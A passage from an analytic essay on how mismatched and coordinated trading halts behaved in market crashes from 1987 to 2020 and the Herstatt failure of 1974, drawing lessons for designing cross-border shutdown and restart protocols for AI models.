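From 11:40 the portfolio insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950 by 2:00, and the last 100 points of that fall came after reports began to circulate that the NYSE might close.

Around the same time, the link between the two markets failed. Arbitrage traders sold baskets of shares through DOT, the NYSE's electronic order system, which now had such a backlog that it was little use to them. With fewer baskets for sale, the Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45. But traders who couldn't sell shares had no reason to buy futures, and the S&P 500 future fell to 20 points below the index. Investors in New York took the gap as a sign that shares would fall, and stopped buying them. The Dow lost more than 250 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738,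 down 508 points, or 22.6 percent, on the day. The S&P 500 future fell 29 percent.

### Tuesday, 20 October 1987

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to keep credit available. Both markets opened much higher. But the NYSE had barred brokers from using DOT to do index arbitrage for their own accounts, so the main link between the markets was broken again, this time on purpose.

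| Time | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 10:30 | S&P 500 future opens up 10 percent, then turns down at 10:00 | Dow gains almost 200 points |
| 10:00 to 12:15 | Future falls 27 percent and is at times 40 points below the index | Many shares stop and restart; the Dow gives up its gains |
| 11:45 | Options exchange halts trading | NYSE stays open |
| 12:15 to 1:05 | Futures exchange halts trading | Dow gains 125 points in 45 minutes |
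| 1:05 to about 1:35 | Future reopens 17 points below the index | Dow loses almost 100 points |
| 2:00 to 3:30 | Future trades | Dow gains 170 points as large companies announce plans to buy back their own shares |

The options exchange stopped trading because its own rule required at least 80 percent of the shares in its index to be open for trading. The futures exchange stopped because individual shares had halted in New York and because of a rumour that the NYSE was about to close. The NYSE stayed open, although trading stopped in 175 of its shares at some point that day.

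Chicago halted partly because of a false rumour. A call from New York might have corrected it, but the halts in individual shares were real, and Chicago might have stopped anyway. This is at least as strong a case for an alert channel as for a shared stopping rule.

Trading in the future then stopped while trading in shares continued, and shares rallied. This is evidence that mismatched halts do not always do harm. The Brady report offers several reasons for the rally. Many portfolio insurers had permission to sell only futures, so the halt locked them out. Bargain hunters could no longer buy cheap futures instead of shares. The frightening gap between the two prices also disappeared from everybody's screens. When the future reopened, the selling resumed and shares fell again.

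In October 1989, by contrast, a halt in futures seems to have driven sellers into shares, as Moser's account in the first section showed. The difference may be who was selling. Stopping one market can protect another if the sellers cannot move between them. Likewise, suspending an AI model in one country should make its neighbours safer if the dangerous users cannot move their activity to another country.

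### How much the broken links explain

The task force concluded that shares, index futures and options "are in fact one market", and traced the problems largely to "the failure of these market segments to act as one". It wanted a single agency, probably the Federal Reserve, to handle the few matters that affected all three. It also wanted the exchanges to agree on trading halts before the next crisis and to keep records showing who was trading across markets.

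Some of the Brady report's remedies had little to do with halts, such as clearing stocks, futures and options together. A clearing house collects money from traders who are losing and pays those who are winning. On Monday the separate clearing houses for futures and options collected $3 billion from their members, some of it for options losses that gains on futures cancelled out. They didn't pay out the gains until the next day. On Tuesday two large firms waited until after 3:00 for $1.5 billion from the futures clearing house, many hours longer than normal, while false rumours spread that it was failing. The report blames the complexity of the system rather than a shortage of money.

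The task force also wanted more consistent margins, the deposits that traders put down. A professional could control $130,000 of shares through a futures contract with $7,500, but had to put down about $35,000 to buy the same shares directly. If the same deposit lets a trader take a much larger position in one of two linked markets, trouble there can easily spread to the other.

The rival explanation is that there were too many sellers. The same report supports this with an estimate that the portfolio insurers' formulas called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales within a few days. The task force accepted that selling on this scale would overwhelm any trading system, and that even a perfectly working arbitrage link could not have transferred it all from futures to shares. Share prices also fell steeply around the world that week. A broken link between Chicago and New York can't have been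 the main reason, although investors abroad were partly reacting to New York.

A rough calculation suggests that the mismatch explains at most two-fifths of Monday's fall. Over the following weeks the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000. If 1,950 was about the right level, some 300 of Monday's 508 points were a lasting fall and about 210 reversed. Only the part that reversed can be blamed on the mismatch, and panic probably caused some of that. This may understate the damage, because the crash itself could have made investors more cautious for months.

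There is good evidence that the broken links between the markets made the worst hours worse. On both days, the largest gaps between futures and shares opened after arbitrage had failed. The evidence that mismatched halts were to blame is much weaker. The links broke on Monday afternoon because the order system was overloaded and on Tuesday morning because of a ban on arbitrage, and a shared rule on when to halt would not have fixed either problem.

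In March 1988 President Reagan set up a working group of the main financial regulators, but neither he nor Congress created the single agency. That October the stock and futures exchanges adopted matching halts of one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and two hours if it fell 400. But the futures exchange also kept its smaller price limits, and one of them stopped only futures trading in October 1989.

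### 6 May 2010

By 2010 a large American company's shares traded on many exchanges at once, so trading halts for the same share could differ between exchanges. The two main US market regulators are the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staff jointly investigated the market events of 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September.

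The day began with worries about Greek debt. By 2:00 pm the Dow was down 161 points, about 1.5 percent, the SEC chair later recounted. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in the E-Mini, the most heavily traded S&P 500 future. The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That instruction worked badly once other traders became nervous. High-speed firms bought contracts and sold them to one another within seconds. According to the final report, in the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, not from the many buyers that high volume normally suggests, and it made the program sell faster.

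The market fell more than 5 percent in a few minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted the E-Mini for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a preset range. Traders could enter orders during the halt but couldn't trade. When trading resumed, the price rebounded.

Shares had a second crisis, in which some kept falling even as futures recovered and a few traded for one cent. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that about 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their price at 2:40, while the rest fell further. By 3:00 most prices were back to reasonable levels. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

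Most of the one-cent trades happened because of stub quotes, which are offers to buy at prices where nobody expects to trade. Exchanges required some dealers always to offer to buy, and a dealer who didn't want to trade could comply by offering a cent. But an investor who sends a market order agrees to take the best price available, and for a few minutes that was sometimes a stub quote.

### Slow exchanges or missing buyers

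In their preliminary report, regulators took two kinds of mismatch seriously. First, when a share's price moved quickly, the NYSE slowed trading in it to give buyers time to arrive, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Second, an exchange normally had to pass an order on if another exchange was showing a better price, but it could bypass an exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to reply. Just before 2:40, two exchanges began bypassing NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner as the NYSE.

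Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, had said early on that differing rules made the disruption worse. The magazine agreed, arguing that slow trading might work when one exchange handled all the trading in a share, but that this was no longer the case.

An invented example separates the effect of the mismatch from the loss of buyers. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at about $40, 600 through the NYSE and 400 elsewhere, and somebody sends a market order to sell 500. If every exchange is running normally, all 500 sell for about $40. If the NYSE has slowed down and the order goes elsewhere, 400 sell for about $40 and the last 100 may sell for a cent because of the mismatch. But suppose buyers have cancelled most of their orders, leaving bids for only 100 shares across all exchanges. Then 400 of the 500 may sell for a cent even if every exchange is running normally.

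The final report mainly blames a lack of buyers and gives the mismatches a minor role. Details in the preliminary report support this. About 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more were exchange-traded funds. Almost all of these had their main listing on NYSE Arca, while the slow trading took place on the NYSE itself, so slow trading can't explain most of the worst falls. The decision to bypass Arca is a more plausible explanation. But bond funds were also listed on Arca, and they generally avoided severe falls. Most of the badly hit funds held shares, whose prices had just become unreliable.

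Slow trading may even have helped. According to the CFTC and SEC, some people thought it had given buyers on the NYSE time to gather and absorb some of the selling.

Buyers left because many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Each firm set its own threshold for these private trading halts. A common threshold would have been dangerous, because all the firms would have stopped buying at the same moment.

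People still argue about what started the fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the official explanation rested on the snowball effects of one large futures sale. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Neither explanation relies on mismatched halts, and of the three episodes this one gives the least support to the claim that they made crashes worse.

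The 2010 crash also provides the best case for a local halt. The Chicago futures exchange paused trading in stock-index futures for five seconds while shares kept trading elsewhere, and futures prices then began to recover. Buyers may have been about to return anyway, and one brief halt is weak evidence. But such a short halt gave sellers hardly any time to move to another market, which is probably why it did no obvious harm.

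### Price bands for single shares

Regulators responded to the crash by coordinating trading halts in individual shares across exchanges. From June 2010, if a large company's share price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading the share for five minutes. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes that November. A joint advisory committee of eight academics and former regulators made 14 recommendations, one of which, according to FOW, was to extend the temporary measures.

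From April 2013 the exchanges replaced these halts with price bands, under a plan called limit up-limit down. Each share may trade only between

lower band = R × (1 − p) and upper band = R × (1 + p)

where R is roughly the average price over the previous five minutes and p is 5 percent for most large companies. If R is $100, nobody may trade below $95 or above $105. If the market gets stuck at one edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share halts trading in it everywhere for five minutes. At the time p doubled just after the opening and just before the close, when prices normally jump about.

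The band moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way gradually, but it can't drop to a cent in a few seconds.

This addressed the problem of exchanges halting the same share at different times. But a fund and the shares it held had separate price bands, so trading in the fund could stop while its holdings still traded, or continue while some of them were halted.

### 24 August 2015

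These separate bands had their first big test on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. On 29 December, SEC staff published a research note about trading on the morning of 24 August, according to Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the note's main findings.

At 9:25 the E-Mini reached its overnight price limit, 5 percent below Friday's close, and stopped trading until 9:30. This left traders without their best guide to prices in the five minutes before shares opened.

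At 9:30 Nasdaq and NYSE Arca opened their shares electronically. The NYSE was slower because it still relied partly on people to set opening prices, especially on volatile days. It had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 and 86 percent by 9:45. Investors could trade stocks that had not yet opened there on rival exchanges, but without the usual opening price as a guide.

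SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, was 7.8 percent below Friday's close by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes of trading, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10 percent below Friday's close.

The price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds) and 220 were in other securities. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

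Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but dealers can't buy a cheap fund while its trading is halted. When some of the shares the fund holds are halted or haven't opened, dealers can't sell those shares and have to guess what they are worth. Either way, a careful dealer will offer a low price or stay out. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning, as SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

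### A local stop that disabled the shared one

The late openings also affected the rule for halting the whole market, which matters for anyone designing AI shutdown rules. That rule applied when the S&P 500 index fell 7 percent, and it had halted trading only once, in 1997. The index's publisher generally took each share's price from the exchange that listed it, but for NYSE shares that hadn't opened, it used Friday's closing price, repeating the error of October 1987.

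Suppose, with invented figures, that companies making up 40 percent of the index haven't opened and the rest have fallen 8 percent. The published index then shows a fall of only

0.6 × 8 = 4.8 percent

The real figures were similar. Hedge Fund Alpha, citing the SEC's note, reports that the published index never fell more than 5.2 percent. The shares held by SPY, valued at current prices from all exchanges, fell 8 percent. An up-to-date index would therefore have triggered a market-wide halt. The lack of a halt was unplanned, but it may have been for the best, since prices began to recover within minutes.

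A shutdown protocol for AI systems could fail for the same reason. Suppose it stops a model worldwide when copies in five countries report the same fault. Three countries notice the fault early and suspend the model, so their copies stop sending reports. If the protocol treats a missing report as evidence that a copy is working, these suspensions make a worldwide stop less likely. A better protocol would treat a suspended copy's status as unknown, or count the suspension as a warning.

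### Three funds with the same shares

The most useful evidence on the 2015 halts comes from funds that should have behaved identically. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares SPY with competing funds from Vanguard and iShares. All three track the S&P 500, so late openings in New York affected their holdings equally.

SPY and the Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the E-Mini. The iShares fund halted twice and traded at extreme prices. Between its two halts, the gap between the highest price a buyer offered and the lowest price a seller would accept was more than 250 times its normal size, while the same gap on the E-Mini was only about 50 percent wider than usual.

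The late openings can't explain this difference, because all three funds faced them. The halts might explain it if they frightened dealers away from the iShares fund. But the price bands halt a fund after its price has moved sharply, so the extreme prices may have caused the halts. The comparison can't show which came first. The economists who ran it called their work preliminary and said they had not set out to test hypotheses.

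Whenever options on the iShares fund were trading, the gap between their bid and ask prices was about as wide as for options on the other two funds. Options traders apparently had a fair idea of what the fund was worth, perhaps because they could look at SPY or the futures, so the trouble seems to have been in trading the fund itself.

The wider figures also point to a shortage of buyers. The SEC analysis covers 462 funds, of which 90 halted at least once. (The covering memo states that 90 had no halts, but the detailed figures show the opposite.) Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds halted, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded. In the opening minutes, orders near the current price were down more than 90 percent from usual levels for exchange-traded products and more than 70 percent for the largest companies. Meanwhile, trading volume in both groups was several times normal, and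 much of it came from people selling with little regard to price.

InvestmentNews reported that QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule. This is evidence against blaming the late openings for the swings.

The case against the way trading restarted is stronger. Trading halted more than four times in 50 of the funds in the SEC's analysis, and 11 times in one of them. A halt is supposed to give buyers time to arrive, so if a fund needs another one minutes later, the first hasn't worked. SEC staff held NYSE Arca's rules partly responsible for the fall in fund prices, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. When Arca reopened a fund after a halt, it limited how far the price could move. If that left sell orders unfilled, they pushed the price back down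 to the lower limit of its band, and trading halted again.

The bands also protected securities unevenly. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close shortly after they opened, but trading halted in only one of them. Trading in a fund could halt repeatedly while a company it held fell 20 percent without a halt.

A shortage of buyers was probably the main cause of the first plunge in 2015. Mismatched halts and badly designed reopenings then kept some funds in trouble after the broad market had begun to recover. This is stronger evidence than 2010 provides that mismatched halts make crashes worse, but only for a minority of funds during part of one morning.

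### What the exchanges changed after 2015

The exchanges began by revising how they set the reference price behind each band, which had caused trouble at the opening. In January 2017 the SEC approved a further amendment that requires other exchanges to wait until the exchange that listed a share has reopened it before they resume trading. Previously, they could resume ten minutes after a halt began. The listing exchanges also adopted a common way of reopening. If market orders remain unmatched, they extend the halt by five minutes and allow a wider range of prices, repeating this until they can match the orders. In 2019 the SEC made the price-band plan permanent and approved ending the doubled bands at the opening for most shares.

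These changes did more to align how markets restart trading than how they halt it. A fund can still halt while the shares it holds keep trading, and a futures exchange can still halt for a few seconds on its own. Both seem tolerable if the halts are short and trading restarts in an orderly way.

AI systems could have a similar problem when they restart. Say two countries suspend a faulty model, and one restarts a repaired version six hours before the other. Customers in both countries then send their backlog of work to the one place where the model is running. If this overloads the model, officials in the second country can't tell whether the repair has failed or there are just too many customers. The two governments could stop the model hours apart without causing this problem, but to prevent it they would need to agree on when to restart.

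## Does stopping everything together calm a crisis or speed it up?

If sellers move to another market when one halts, the obvious remedy is to halt both together. American exchanges agreed to do this in October 1988, and most other large markets later adopted their own circuit breakers. A joint halt prevents sellers from moving to another market, at least within the country, and gives everyone the same few minutes to read the news and find cash.

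A circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall sharply, also gives traders a new reason to sell. Traders who think the market is about to close may try to get out first, and their selling brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. It resembles a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, note that similar runs can happen in share markets, where a circuit breaker is the standard remedy. So a circuit breaker might start a run as well as stop one.

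### Why traders sell early

Traders who need cash tonight have a reason to sell before a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the magnet effect can appear even when nobody needs cash or panics.

Their model has two groups of investors who see the same news but disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell some shares whenever prices fall. Once it closes they can't sell, and bad news could leave them owing more than they own. So before a closure, they sell the shares they bought with borrowed money to clear their debt. Only the pessimists can buy these shares, so the price falls to what the pessimists think they are worth.

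Without a halt rule, the price is roughly

P = w × A + (1 − w) × B

where A is the optimists' valuation, B the pessimists', and w the optimists' share of all wealth. At the moment of closure the price is simply B, however rich the optimists are.

Suppose shares closed at 100 yesterday and a rule stops trading for the day if they fall to 95. Optimists, who hold 90 percent of the wealth, value the shares at 100, and pessimists value them at 98. Without the rule, the price is 99.8. Bad news then lowers both valuations by 3, to 97 and 95. Without the rule, the price would fall by 3 to 96.8 and trading would continue. With the rule, the optimists sell, the price falls by nearly 5 to the pessimists' valuation of 95, and the market closes.

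Chen, Petukhov and Wang's 2017 draft gives figures for a market that normally moves about 3 percent a day and has a 5 percent trigger. Early in the day, volatility (how much prices swing) reaches 6 percent at the trigger, almost twice what it would be without the rule. Later, it reaches only 4.5 percent, because a closure would trap investors for less time. The rule makes the largest daily swings rarer and medium-sized ones more common, which a regulator worried mainly about disasters might accept. But a regulator who chooses a trigger using data from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will hit it.

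In this model, the trigger closes the market for the rest of the day, so the results apply better to a final closure than to a 15-minute pause. The draft also leaves out panic and other market failures, so a halt can only do harm in the model. According to the later abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

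The researchers also checked the model against trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market got closer to a trigger, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. That fits the model, but markets tend to become more volatile whenever they fall, so it is hard to know how much of the change the rule caused. The days when trading was halted are a more direct test.

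### 27 October 1997

The first common halt came nine years after the exchanges agreed to the rule, and it came after too small a fall because they had set the triggers in Dow points instead of percentages. The first trigger, 250 points, was a 12 percent fall in 1988 but only 4.5 percent by July 1996, because the Dow had risen. The SEC wanted halts only in declines of "historic proportions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the Dow kept rising, so the new triggers also came to represent smaller percentage falls.

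On 27 October, as markets in Asia fell, the Dow dropped 350 points, or 4.54 percent, by 2:36 pm. The market had fallen at least that much on 11 days since 1945. The drop triggered a half-hour halt in trading of shares, options and index futures. After trading reopened at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second trigger, which ended trading for the day. It closed down 554 points, or 7.2 percent.

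The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) looked for a magnet effect and found mixed evidence for the first trigger. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow was within seven points of it, but then recovered about 70 points in the next eleven minutes, and trading volume didn't surge just before the halt. The evidence for the second trigger looks stronger. Shares in large companies fell by 0.10 percent a minute on the way to it, compared with 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt. Nearly all the firms SEC staff interviewed said it had a strong pull.

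Even so, those firms couldn't tell whether traders feared the trigger itself or an early end to the trading day. The market also fell in bursts, rather than steadily faster as it neared the trigger. The staff concluded that one afternoon was not enough evidence to settle the question.

The half-hour pause seems to have been harmless but not very useful. Trading had been orderly, so there was little to sort out, and most firms simply waited. The next morning the Dow fell a further 188 points before rallying to close 4.7 percent up.

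The common halt covered only American markets. On 28 October Tokyo closed down 4 percent and Hong Kong 14 percent, while London fell 9 percent at first. Some traders blamed the early close in New York for adding to the uncertainty, and SEC staff thought it might have contributed. But foreign markets had also dropped after earlier American falls without a common halt.

In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and arranged to recalculate them every quarter.

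### China, January 2016

China's market-wide circuit breaker was in force for four trading days. After a crash in 2015, regulators introduced a rule that would halt trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

The index hit the first trigger at 1:12 pm on 4 January, the first day of the new rule. It hit the second less than seven minutes after trading resumed. The next morning, a spokesman for the regulator said the halt had done some good as a cooling-off period and that investors needed time to adjust, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). On 7 January the market opened at 9:30, halted at 9:42, reopened 15 minutes later and fell to the second trigger within about two minutes. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening.

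China's securities regulator said a "magnet effect" had sped up the market's falls but denied that the circuit breaker was their main cause, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. Analysts thought the triggers were too low and too close together, Reuters reported in *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

Investors had other reasons to sell. The yuan had just fallen to a five-year low, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. These reasons make it harder to accept the claim in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) that the new rule was the most important difference between those days and the calmer months before.

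Their detailed results show that sudden jumps in futures prices became more likely as the index neared a level that would halt trading. Prices did not become more likely to fall, and ordinary volatility held steady. More traders wanted to trade immediately near these levels, but the number of offers available to them hardly changed. In a comparison period without the halt rule, the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt, but being near that level did not change the likelihood of jumps.

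Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, studied more than 30 million observations of individual shares. They found that prices tended to fall further near a trigger, and that the effect was larger for the trigger that ended the day's trading than for the one that paused it for 15 minutes. The two studies had different results for steady falls, perhaps because one looked at futures and the other at shares, but both found some form of magnet effect.

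### March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each fall triggered a 15-minute halt in all American share and options markets. The index never reached the 13 percent fall that would have triggered a second halt on the same day, though it was down 12.2 percent at one point on 16 March.

The exchanges, advised by large trading firms, reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and second-to-second price swings soon subsided. They also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March, for instance, the index fell just over 6 percent and then rose again.

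The exchanges were judging their own rule, and the four days were a limited test of it. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. Most of the fall on those mornings reflected overnight news, and traders had little time to react to an approaching trigger. 18 March was the only day when prices slid towards the trigger for a couple of hours.

Later research is fairly favourable to the halts. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study of trades and quotes on those days, found that traders held back just before the halts rather than rushing to sell, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found bigger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices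 had fallen faster as they approached the trigger. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning and told Vereckey that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

| Episode | First trigger | Second trigger | Gap in percentage points | What the second trigger did | Trading time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.6 | Ended the day | 24 minutes |
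| China, 4 January 2016 | 5 percent | 7 percent | 2 | Ended the day | Under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5 percent | 7 percent | 2 | Ended the day | About 2 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7 percent | 13 percent | 6 | Would have paused trading for 15 minutes | Market never reached it |

The best evidence for a magnet effect comes from triggers that ended trading for the day and were set close to an earlier trigger. This makes sense if traders mainly fear being unable to trade, since a short pause with the next trigger far away doesn't keep them out of the market for long. The American market still closes for the day after a 20 percent fall. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about that trigger because the market has never come close to it. A fall of 17 or 18 percent might produce the rush to sell that didn't happen in 2020.

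### When AI does the trading

In 1997 several firms that traded by computer model told SEC staff that they hadn't sold more as the market approached the triggers for a trading halt. Their models took no account of halts, and nobody could add them in an afternoon. An AI system trained on market data from 2016 and 2020 could learn about halts without anybody programming them in. It might learn to sell before a halt, which would strengthen the magnet effect, or to buy, since prices rose shortly after the market reopened on 9 March 2020. If many firms used similar systems, the systems would probably all buy or all sell at the same time.

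The International Monetary Fund has come closest to proposing a change to the halts themselves. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised regulators and exchanges to adjust circuit breakers and review the deposits that traders put down, because AI could make price moves faster and larger. The advice is sensible but leaves the hard choices to the exchanges. If prices fall faster, the market gets from one trigger to the next sooner, which is a reason to set the triggers further apart. Setting triggers at smaller falls would stop a rapid decline earlier but would also bring back the problem of 1997.

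Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, warned in a May 2024 speech called "Monsters in the deep?" that trading systems might learn to profit from instability and so make it worse. He wanted firms to test such systems together in simulated markets and to place tight limits on their losses. The tests could reveal a magnet effect before real money was at stake. The loss limits are riskier if many systems reach them together. In May 2010, private limits of this kind helped drive buyers out of the market.

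The committee warned in April 2025, in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and react alike in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board had raised the same concern in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Board focused on getting better information about how firms use AI and on checking whether existing rules are adequate, and in October 2025 it published a follow-up report on how to monitor AI use. Exchanges can't judge how quickly AI trading might reach a trigger without knowing how many firms depend on the same model, so they need information about firms' AI use before they can redesign their trading halts.

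### What a common halt needs, and whether AI has it

China's trading halts failed within four days, even though it had one index, one regulator, a few exchanges and a common timetable. A common halt would be hard to run without these conditions, but they aren't enough to make it work.

All US stock exchanges use the S&P 500 to decide when to halt trading together. Its publisher recalculates the index every second, and an automatic system compares it with the triggers and sends out a halt message if a trigger is reached. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group considered using the price of a fund or futures contract instead, but preferred an index because a brief shortage of buyers can distort the price of any single product.

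AI has no such number, though governments could count affected customers, confirmed break-ins or countries reporting the same fault. Their laws already use different thresholds, and any threshold they chose would also need regular revision. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so this threshold may go out of date as the 350-point trigger did.

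Chen doubts that price alone should trigger a market halt, and wants regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. The same advice suits AI shutdown protocols, since one triggered by complaints could stop a harmless model after a frightening news story. Requiring confirmed break-ins instead would make such mistakes less likely.

Governments could create a wide gap between triggers simply by choosing to. Suppose a protocol cuts off a model's agents after 100 confirmed break-ins and suspends the whole model after 120. Once the agents stop, every customer will expect the suspension and hurry to finish work or move it elsewhere. If suspension instead required 1,000 break-ins and a person's approval, customers would have much less reason to hurry.

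Customers who rush to finish work before a shutdown add to the load, but attackers who rush also bring the shutdown nearer, because the protocol counts attacks and not ordinary use. A gang that planned to break into 200 companies over a week has a reason to try all of them tonight if it expects to lose the model tomorrow. With open-weight models, news of a coming ban would encourage people to download copies while they could. So a government that plans to withdraw a dangerous model should probably not announce the date in advance.

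The United States has few stock exchanges and all must register with the SEC, so a halt binds all of them. In March 2020, each halt covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option. The closest match in AI is the small group of companies that run the most capable closed models. Governments don't license these companies as they do exchanges, but could reach all of them with a few calls. Those calls would not stop people from running downloaded copies of open-weight models, so the most determined attackers would still have an alternative.

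Even markets don't stop instantly. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) gave 9:58 as the time of the final halt in Shanghai on 7 January 2016, but trades continued until 9:59:09. The Shanghai exchange explained that it took time to calculate an index from two exchanges' shares, send it out and stop the trading systems. As a result, the 5 and 7 percent triggers took effect when the index had fallen 5.38 and 7.21 percent, according to Tang (唐, 2016).

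In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange didn't receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff listened to a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had opened before each trigger, and halted trading manually about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, with no obvious harm.

AI companies' servers keep time well enough for this purpose, but the companies lack a common message that every provider would recognise as genuine and know how to act on. The conference call, which linked exchanges, clearing houses and regulators until everything was trading again, suggests a simple way to start. A similar call between AI providers and a few governments would be slower than an automatic order but much faster than separate legal proceedings in each country.

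Rehearsals helped the American exchanges agree on how to reopen after a halt. By 2020 the markets were testing the halt system four times a year, and each exchange had to join at least two of the tests. While preparing a 2019 test of the day after a 20 percent fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening that morning. They agreed on one procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September. Real halts helped too. Some traders were unsure about the order rules after the first halt in March 2020, but less so after the later ones.

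People should also be able to learn something useful during a pause. In Magnani and Munro's laboratory market (*Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*), halts could make trading behaviour worse when investors received poor information, but could leave investors better off when the information was good. Since October 2020, American index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a price to guide them.

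An AI provider could do something similar by restarting a repaired model for a small group of test customers, publishing the results, and then letting everyone else back in. Governments and providers could practise this on a weekend with an old model that few people still use. If two countries disagreed about who may restart a model or what counts as repaired, they would find out before a real shutdown, when a hospital might be waiting to use the model again.

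## What happened when regulators in other countries learned too late

When American markets halted together in March 2020, the exchanges were already on a conference call. That was fairly easy to arrange because they all operated under one government. The exchanges that misread one another in 1987 also shared a government. When a failure crosses a border, the officials who see it first may have no duty to tell anyone abroad, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet.

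In 1974, 2008 and 2022, people in other countries found out what was happening only after they had paid out money, set an interest rate or watched their share prices collapse. In 2023, foreign regulators had known for months that Credit Suisse might fail and had helped prepare for it, so its case is a much better test of a standing response arrangement.

### Herstatt, 26 June 1974

Bankhaus Herstatt was a small German bank that traded heavily in foreign currency. German authorities closed it on a Wednesday at 3:30 pm Frankfurt time, according to Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk*. German markets had finished for the day, but it was only 10:30 am in New York.

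A currency trade involves two payments, usually in two countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a New York bank agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for $10 million, with both payments due that Wednesday. The New York bank pays the marks in Germany during German banking hours. Herstatt owes the dollars in New York, where the business day has barely begun. When the news arrives, the bank that handles Herstatt's dollars stops paying them out. The New York bank has already paid its marks and must wait with the other creditors for whatever is left.

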